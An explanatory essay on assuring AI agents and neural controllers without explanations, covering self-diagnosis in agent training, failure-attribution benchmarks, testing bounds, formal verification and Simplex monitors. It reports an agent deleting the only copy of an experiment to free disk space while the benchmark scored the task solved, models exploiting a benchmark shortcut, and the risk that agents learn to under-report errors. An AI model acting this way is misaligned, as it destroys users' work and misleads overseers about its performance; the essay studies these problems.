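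Agents built on language models often get a single reward at the end of a long task. In GRPO, a common training method, the agent attempts each task several times, and every step of an attempt gets credit equal to that attempt's reward minus the group's average. If two of eight attempts succeed with a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, each step of the successful ones gets 0.75 and each step of the others gets −0.25, before rescaling. If all eight fail, every step gets 0 and the agent learns nothing. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *My FAULT*, found that 59% to 64% of groups had identical outcomes in preliminary training on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text.

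Their remedy is to let the agent diagnose its own attempts:

1. After an attempt, the model lists its errors. For each, it gives a type, a step and an exact quotation from that step, and a program checks the step and the quotation against the record.
2. A regression over attempts at the same task estimates how strongly each type of error goes together with failure.
3. The program takes a limited penalty off the credit of the steps that contain errors, with larger deductions for costlier types.

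With self-diagnosis, 95% of groups provided a usable signal, compared with 41% for GRPO. An agent with 4 billion parameters trained this way succeeded in about 91% of unseen ALFWorld tasks. From the same starting point, GRPO reached 71.6% and GiGPO, which compares steps taken in similar situations, reached 80.6%. On shorter tasks that involved searching for answers, self-diagnosis did slightly worse than both.

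This is the most direct evidence that something like self-explanation can help a system judge its actions, but it is limited. The first diagnoses came from a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and learning to imitate them raised GRPO's success rate from 49.3% to 71.6% before self-diagnosis affected the rewards. The regression finds associations, so an error that accompanies failure without causing it can also be penalized. Zhu and colleagues also kept the text of the diagnoses out of the reward-based updates, because the agent might otherwise have learned to report fewer errors.

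### How well models locate a failure

The diagnoses are useful only if models can find the step that went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) calls a step a decisive error if replacing it with a correct one, and adjusting what follows, would turn failure into success. If several steps qualify, the earliest counts. The paper's benchmark, Who&When, contains failures from 127 systems in which several language-model agents work together. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours finding the decisive errors in the logs, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

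The best method for identifying the right agent succeeded in 53.5% of cases. The best method for finding the right step succeeded in only 14.2%, compared with about 11.6% for random guessing. Accuracy fell towards zero in the longest logs. GPT-4o was the main judge and also ran all the agents in the larger part of the benchmark, so in that part it was judging its own output. The methods were more reliable in aggregate than on single cases. In the part with one fixed team of agents, every method correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often.

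Newer models do better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested several on the same benchmark in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. GPT-5.6 Terra found the right step in 52.38% of short runs, which average 9 steps. Opus 4.8 did best on long runs, which average 29 steps, finding the right step in 39.29% of them. The percentages for long runs are all multiples of 1/28, which suggests a test set of 28 runs, so small differences between models mean little.

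Zheng and colleagues also trained linear probes on the activations of small open models. For Qwen 7B, a probe identified the faulty step in 47.62% of short runs, while the best of three prompts reached 14.29%. They conclude that the models' activations contain more information about the failure than their answers do. As with other probes, the higher accuracy could partly reflect what the probe learned from its training labels. The paper's second experiment is better evidence. Zheng and colleagues found attention heads that tend to focus on the faulty step and used those heads' votes to steer the heads that produce the answer. This raised Qwen 7B's accuracy on short runs to 30.16%, so at least some of the information was usable.

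High scores on such tests can themselves come from a shortcut. The newer benchmark Who&When Pro has more reliable labels because, as *ReCast* (2026) describes, it was built by inserting an error into a successful run and keeping only the runs that then failed. But *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found that in one of the benchmark's agent systems, the agent's written reasoning stopped at the inserted error in 310 of 311 runs. Models trained on these labels located the error in at least 99.7% of runs, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error. The trained models had relied on where the reasoning stopped. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3, without such training, scored between 56% and 59% and depended on this cue much less.

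Errors that agents make on their own in long runs are a harder test. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) had people mark the first mistake in 2,518 runs of agents that wrote software, operated computers or analysed scientific data. The best of six leading models found the first mistake in 26.8% of software runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs. A model with only 4 billion parameters, trained on such labels, did better than all six. Using it to choose among an agent's attempts at computer-terminal tasks raised the success rate from 81.8% to 90.2%.

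The agents never noticed their mistake in 38.5% of the runs, and recovered from it in 30.5%. Noticing a mistake and recovering from it were less closely linked than the claim about explanation implies. Software agents were often unaware of their mistakes but recovered anyway, because error messages and failed tests redirected them. Computer-use agents more often noticed that something was wrong, but got less useful feedback and stayed stuck.

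Agents are also poor judges of whether they succeeded. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), a Gemini model asked after its runs predicted a success rate of 77%, but the true rate was 22%. An agent that relied on its own judgment to choose what to repeat would repeat many failures.

Even a correct record of success can be a poor reason to repeat an action. Rahman and colleagues describe a run in which an agent ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest directory it could find. The build worked and the benchmark scored the task as solved, but the directory had held the only copy of a long-running experiment.

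### When an unexplained success is good evidence

A success is evidence for an action to the extent that it was more likely with the action than without it. Suppose a delivery arrives on time with probability 0.9 if a new route helps, and with probability 0.6 if the route makes no difference. One on-time delivery multiplies the odds that the route helps by only 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, while ten independent on-time deliveries multiply them by about 58. If the probability without a helpful route were 0.05 instead of 0.6, a single on-time delivery would multiply the odds by 18.

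Someone who cannot explain a success can therefore still have good reason to repeat the action, under these conditions:

1. There are enough results to outweigh luck, including results of doing something else in the same situation.
2. Whatever prompted the action did not also affect the result, or the record shows what prompted it. Choosing some actions at random ensures the first of these.
3. The score covers everything that matters, including damage along the way, and people still want the result.
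4. The next situation is like the earlier ones in every respect on which the success depended.
5. If the action fails next time, somebody will find out soon, and the harm will be small enough to accept.

A simulator can meet all five conditions for a narrow task, which is why reinforcement learning works there without explanations. On public roads the fifth condition often fails, because a controller cannot use trial and error to learn which pedestrians to brake for.

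The fourth is the hardest to check, because without an explanation nobody knows what the success depended on. A car that brakes for either obstacles or a lit dashboard lamp may complete thousands of trips after its developers cover the dashboard. Those trips are good evidence for the next one in the same car, but not for a new model with an uncovered dashboard. An engineer who has tested the controller with the lamp on and off can recognise that this difference matters, even if the car can't.

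## What testing and proof can assure without an explanation

Engineers can have good evidence that an action is worth repeating, or that a whole controller is safe, without being able to explain why. They get evidence of safety either by counting failures in tests or by proving from the network's weights that a certain failure cannot happen.

### How much testing a low failure rate takes

Suppose a controller fails with an unknown probability p in each independent trial. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. If an engineer sees none, they can reject, with 95% confidence, every p that would make this chance smaller than 5%. The largest p that survives is given by

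(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
p ≈ 3/n

The last step holds because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be 3 in 1,000. If one of the trials fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

Aviation authorities aim to keep failures that would destroy an airliner below one per billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take three billion flight hours without such a failure. One aircraft would have to fly continuously for about 340,000 years, and a fleet of 1,000 for about 340 years.

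Fatal road accidents are more common, so a test can detect them sooner. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report, starts from an American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the same formula, a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. Some of the report's other comparisons would take hundreds of billions of miles, and it concludes that test-driving alone cannot provide sufficient evidence of safety. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reported passing 100 million miles in 2025, but it drove most of them in public service, when any remaining faults could already hurt people.

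The formula also assumes that the test conditions match those in use. *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?* (Thomas, 2016), a reply on a mailing list for safety engineers, pointed out that the comparison with human drivers holds only under "the same range and frequency of conditions" that they face. Retraining also produces a new controller, and the old miles count as evidence for it only if the change did not affect whatever made those miles safe.

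### Moore's result on sealed machines

A finite number of tests may not identify a machine, even if repeating a test always gives the same result. Edward Moore studied this in "Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines" (1956), using machines with a finite number of internal states. Each input moves the machine to another state, and the experimenter sees only the inputs and outputs.

Moore showed that for any experiment on such a machine, there is another machine that gives the same outputs in that experiment but behaves differently in some other one. For example, a car might brake for every obstacle in a test of a million frames but contain a counter that disables the brake in the next frame. A longer test would reveal this counter, but not one set to a number beyond the length of that test.

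Testing can fully determine a controller's behaviour if the analyst can reset it, as a simulator allows, and knows that it has at most n states. If two machines of that size behave differently when started from their initial states, some sequence of at most 2n − 1 inputs will reveal the difference, so it is enough to try every sequence of that length. With two possible inputs and ten states, this takes 2¹⁹ sequences, or about 524,000. With 20 states it takes about 550 billion.

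A learned controller has far more states than that. A memory of just 32 numbers, each 32 bits long, allows up to 2¹⁰²⁴ states, so the guarantee exists but is useless in practice.

### Proof from the weights

In formal verification, an engineer writes down a property, such as "the car brakes at half pressure or more whenever an obstacle is within a set distance", and a program tries to prove that it holds for every input in a given range, without trying each one. The program needs the network's weights but not an interpretation of them.

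The small network sets brake pressure from speed v and distance d, with h₁ = max(0, 2v − d), h₂ = max(0, v − 25) and brake = 0.05 h₁ + 0.1 h₂. For speeds from 20 to 22 metres per second and distances from 25 to 30 metres, 2v − d lies between 40 − 30 = 10 and 44 − 25 = 19, and h₂ is 0, so the brake pressure lies between 0.5 and 0.95. This calculation proves these bounds for the infinitely many inputs in these ranges, without using the fact that 2v is the distance covered in two seconds.

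Such bounds are often too loose. For example, suppose a network has g₁ = max(0, S + L), g₂ = max(0, S + L − 1) and brake = g₁ − g₂, where the sensor S and lamp L can take any value from 0 to 1. Here g₁ lies between 0 and 2 and g₂ between 0 and 1, so these bounds show only that the output lies between −1 and 2. The program then splits the problem into two cases. If S + L is at most 1, g₂ is 0 and the output is S + L. If S + L is more than 1, the output is S + L − (S + L − 1) = 1. The output therefore always lies between 0 and 1. The proof works even though neither unit stands for the obstacle or the lamp.

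With 300 units there could be 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, roughly a 1 followed by 90 zeros. Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues dealt with a problem of this size in *Reluplex* (2017). They studied 45 networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises drones how to turn to avoid other aircraft. The networks, each with 300 units in six layers, were meant to replace a large look-up table. One property they checked was that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within certain ranges of distance and speed.

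Reluplex looks for an input that breaks the property. It first treats each unit's output as a free number, which leaves linear equations and inequalities that a standard method can solve. It then repairs the units whose outputs don't equal max(0, input), and splits a unit into two cases only when repeated repairs fail. If no case has a solution, the property holds. Some of the original proofs took seconds, others took days, and some never finished.

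### What current tools can prove

The 2026 results are much better. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. They proved the property in 139 cases and found an input that broke it in the other 47. The main track had 24 sets with 3,373 problems, and the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them. The previous competition had eight teams and 16 sets of problems in its main track, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

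| Problem set | Parameters | Problems | Most settled by one tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision advice for aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 186 |
| Steering a taxiing aircraft | 203,000 | 60 | 60 |
| Stability of a simulated quadrotor | 275 | 80 | 80 |
| Classifying photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 160 |

A network's size only partly determines how hard a verification problem is. The competition included an image network with 138 million parameters, but the best tool settled only 38 of 60 problems on a set of much smaller image networks. Those networks were chosen partly because proofs about them had timed out before. One team generates difficult problems by rewriting a network so that it computes the same function but is harder to verify.

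One entrant, SobolBox, treats the network as a black box and searches for bad inputs by sampling and optimisation. It found 42 of the 47 ACAS Xu violations, so black-box testing can do well when there are only five inputs. When its search finds nothing close to a violation, it reports that the property holds, but its developer acknowledges that this is not a proof.

Verification programs can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a report that none exists is harder to check. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. Such proofs would be particularly useful for tools like Vibecheck, the runner-up, whose developers generated its code with an AI system over two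 months. Rounding is another source of error, because many proofs assume exact arithmetic but computers round every result.

### Networks in a control loop

A proof about one decision does not show that a series of decisions is safe, because each action changes the next input. To verify the whole control loop, engineers also need a model of the controller's surroundings, which is typically a set of differential equations, according to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025). The verification program starts with a range of possible states. At each time step, it calculates a range containing every action the network could take, then a range containing every resulting state. These ranges include some states that cannot occur, and this excess can grow until the program can no longer prove anything.

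In *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025) describe 12 such problems, which they gave to five tools. In one, a network with five layers of 20 units controls a car's acceleration. The car ahead brakes, and the tool has to prove that the gap stays above a safe distance for five seconds. The safe distance is 10 metres plus the distance the car travels in 1.4 seconds, or 52 metres at the initial speed of about 30 metres per second. The gap starts between 79 and 100 metres, and the car's initial speed can vary by only 0.2 metres per second. A successful proof would not cover the sixth second or a car that started at 31 metres per second.

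The proof also depends on how the model represents the controller. Four of the tools modeled the controller as updating its action at fixed intervals, while the fifth, immrax, modeled it as reacting continuously. This led to different results on two problems. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, applied four tools to 12 problems. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues note that verification still can't handle the very large networks in many real applications.

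Some proofs cover unlimited time. An engineer looks for a set of safe states from which the controller's next action always leads to another state in the set. In the 2026 network competition, three tools settled all 12 problems of this kind, which involved two to six state variables, proving six and refuting six. The quadrotor problems also concern stability, but they replace the real physics with a small neural network trained to approximate the quadrotor's motion. The proofs therefore hold for a real quadrotor only as far as that approximation does.

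### Choosing the property

A correct proof of the wrong property can leave a serious fault in place. In the network with brake = g₁ − g₂, if S = 1 then S + L is at least 1, so the output is 1. This proves that the car always brakes for obstacles, but the car also stays stopped on an empty road because of its dashboard lamp.

A second property would reveal the fault. If the engineer asks the program to prove that the car never brakes when S = 0, whatever the value of L, the program will return L = 1 as a counterexample. This is an advantage over tests that start from a suspected cause, because the engineer only has to think of unnecessary braking and doesn't have to suspect the lamp.

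Such a property is much harder to write for a camera image, because nobody can define "empty road" as a range of pixel values. Most image problems in the 2026 competition therefore test whether the output stays correct when every pixel changes slightly, for example by 1/255 of its range. A lamp coming on changes its pixels by far more. Another set of problems covers camera movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. The best tools settled 99 of those 100 problems, but these results provide little evidence about the larger camera movements that made robot models fail.

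One way around this is to attach a second network that generates images from a few meaningful numbers. In the taxiing problems, two numbers represent the aircraft's position and heading, and two represent variations in the scene. The property can then refer to position and heading, but the proof covers only images that the generator can produce. For example, it does not cover images of a lit lamp if the generator never produces them.

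### Monitors that take over

Engineers can also leave the controller unexplained and limit the damage it can do. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), Lui Sha described a design called Simplex, in which a complex controller works alongside a simple one that engineers understand and trust. A monitor checks the system's state at every step and switches to the simple controller before it is too late for that controller to keep the system safe.

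For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the simple controller could just apply full braking. If the car travels at speed v, the monitor takes t seconds to react and the brakes slow the car by a metres per second every second, it has to switch when the distance falls to

d = vt + v²/(2a)

At 20 metres per second, with t = 0.1 and a = 8, the stopping distance is 2 + 25 = 27 metres. On ice, with a = 2, it is 102 metres. A monitor that can't distinguish ice from dry road has to use the larger figure to be safe, so on a dry road it will often override a controller that was about to brake in time. The guarantee therefore reduces performance, and the reduction grows as the monitor's information becomes more uncertain.

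The monitor also needs a distance measurement. If this comes from the same vision network that the controller uses, both will miss any obstacle that the network misses. Some systems also lack a simple safe action. An aircraft, for example, cannot stop in mid-air. A monitor, like a proof, covers only the dangers somebody has specified. The monitor in this example would do nothing about the car in frame 90, because a stationary car is in no danger of hitting an obstacle.

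### What authorities ask for

For conventional software, aviation authorities rely largely on the development process rather than requiring three billion hours of testing. Engineers trace each requirement to the code that implements it and test whether the code meets it. This is hard to do with a neural network, because no single weight implements a requirement.

In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out an alternative in a concept paper on machine learning that assists people or works with them. EASA asks for "learning assurance", meaning evidence about the training data, the training process and the network's performance within defined operating conditions. It also asks for explanations suited to the needs of two groups, with some for developers, certifiers and investigators and others for the system's users. The paper was guidance, and in November 2025 EASA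 proposed more formal specifications, with consultation running into February 2026. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) gives principles rather than detailed requirements, and treats systems that keep learning in service separately from those with frozen weights.

Lemos (2022), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Flight Control through Reward Decomposition*, argued that pilots and certifiers must always know how automation reaches its decisions, and that learned controllers without explanations might never be used in real flight control systems. EASA takes a less absolute position in its paper, adjusting the explanation to its audience and asking for other evidence as well.

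The rules for cars put more weight on results. The European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles requires a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, tests, and reports on vehicles in service. It suggests a target of one death per ten million hours of operation. By the 3/n rule, showing this by testing alone would take 30 million hours without a death, or more than three years for 1,000 vehicles driving day and night. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles without prior federal approval. In 2021, the federal road safety agency ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving, which helps regulators find faults after release.

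### Whether assurance can replace explanation

The philosopher Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that careful evidence of accuracy can matter more than an explanation. His example is aspirin, which doctors prescribed for decades before anyone knew how it worked. For controllers, this argument is strongest where the inputs are few and have clear meanings, as in ACAS Xu. An engineer can then state what the network must do over the whole range of inputs. A proof that it does so covers cases nobody thought to test, and explaining the network's units would add little to that guarantee.

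The comparison with medicine is weaker for a car with a camera. A drug trial can recruit patients like those who will take the drug, but road conditions change, and engineers have to guess which changes to test unless they know what the network relies on. If they know that it relies on a dashboard lamp, they can test it with the lamp on, specify a property about the lamp for a proof, or hide the lamp from the camera.

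An explanation can also reduce the amount of testing. Suppose a controller without memory has 20 inputs that are each on or off. Testing every combination takes about a million trials, but if only three of the inputs affect its action, eight are enough. That saving is safe only if the explanation is right, and a proof can sometimes establish this. To show that the lamp has no influence, for example, a program would have to prove that

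brake(S, L) = brake(S, L′)

for every S and every pair of lamp values L and L′. This compares two runs of the same network, which the competition's older standard format could not express. Ladner and colleagues report that the new format, released in 2026, can.
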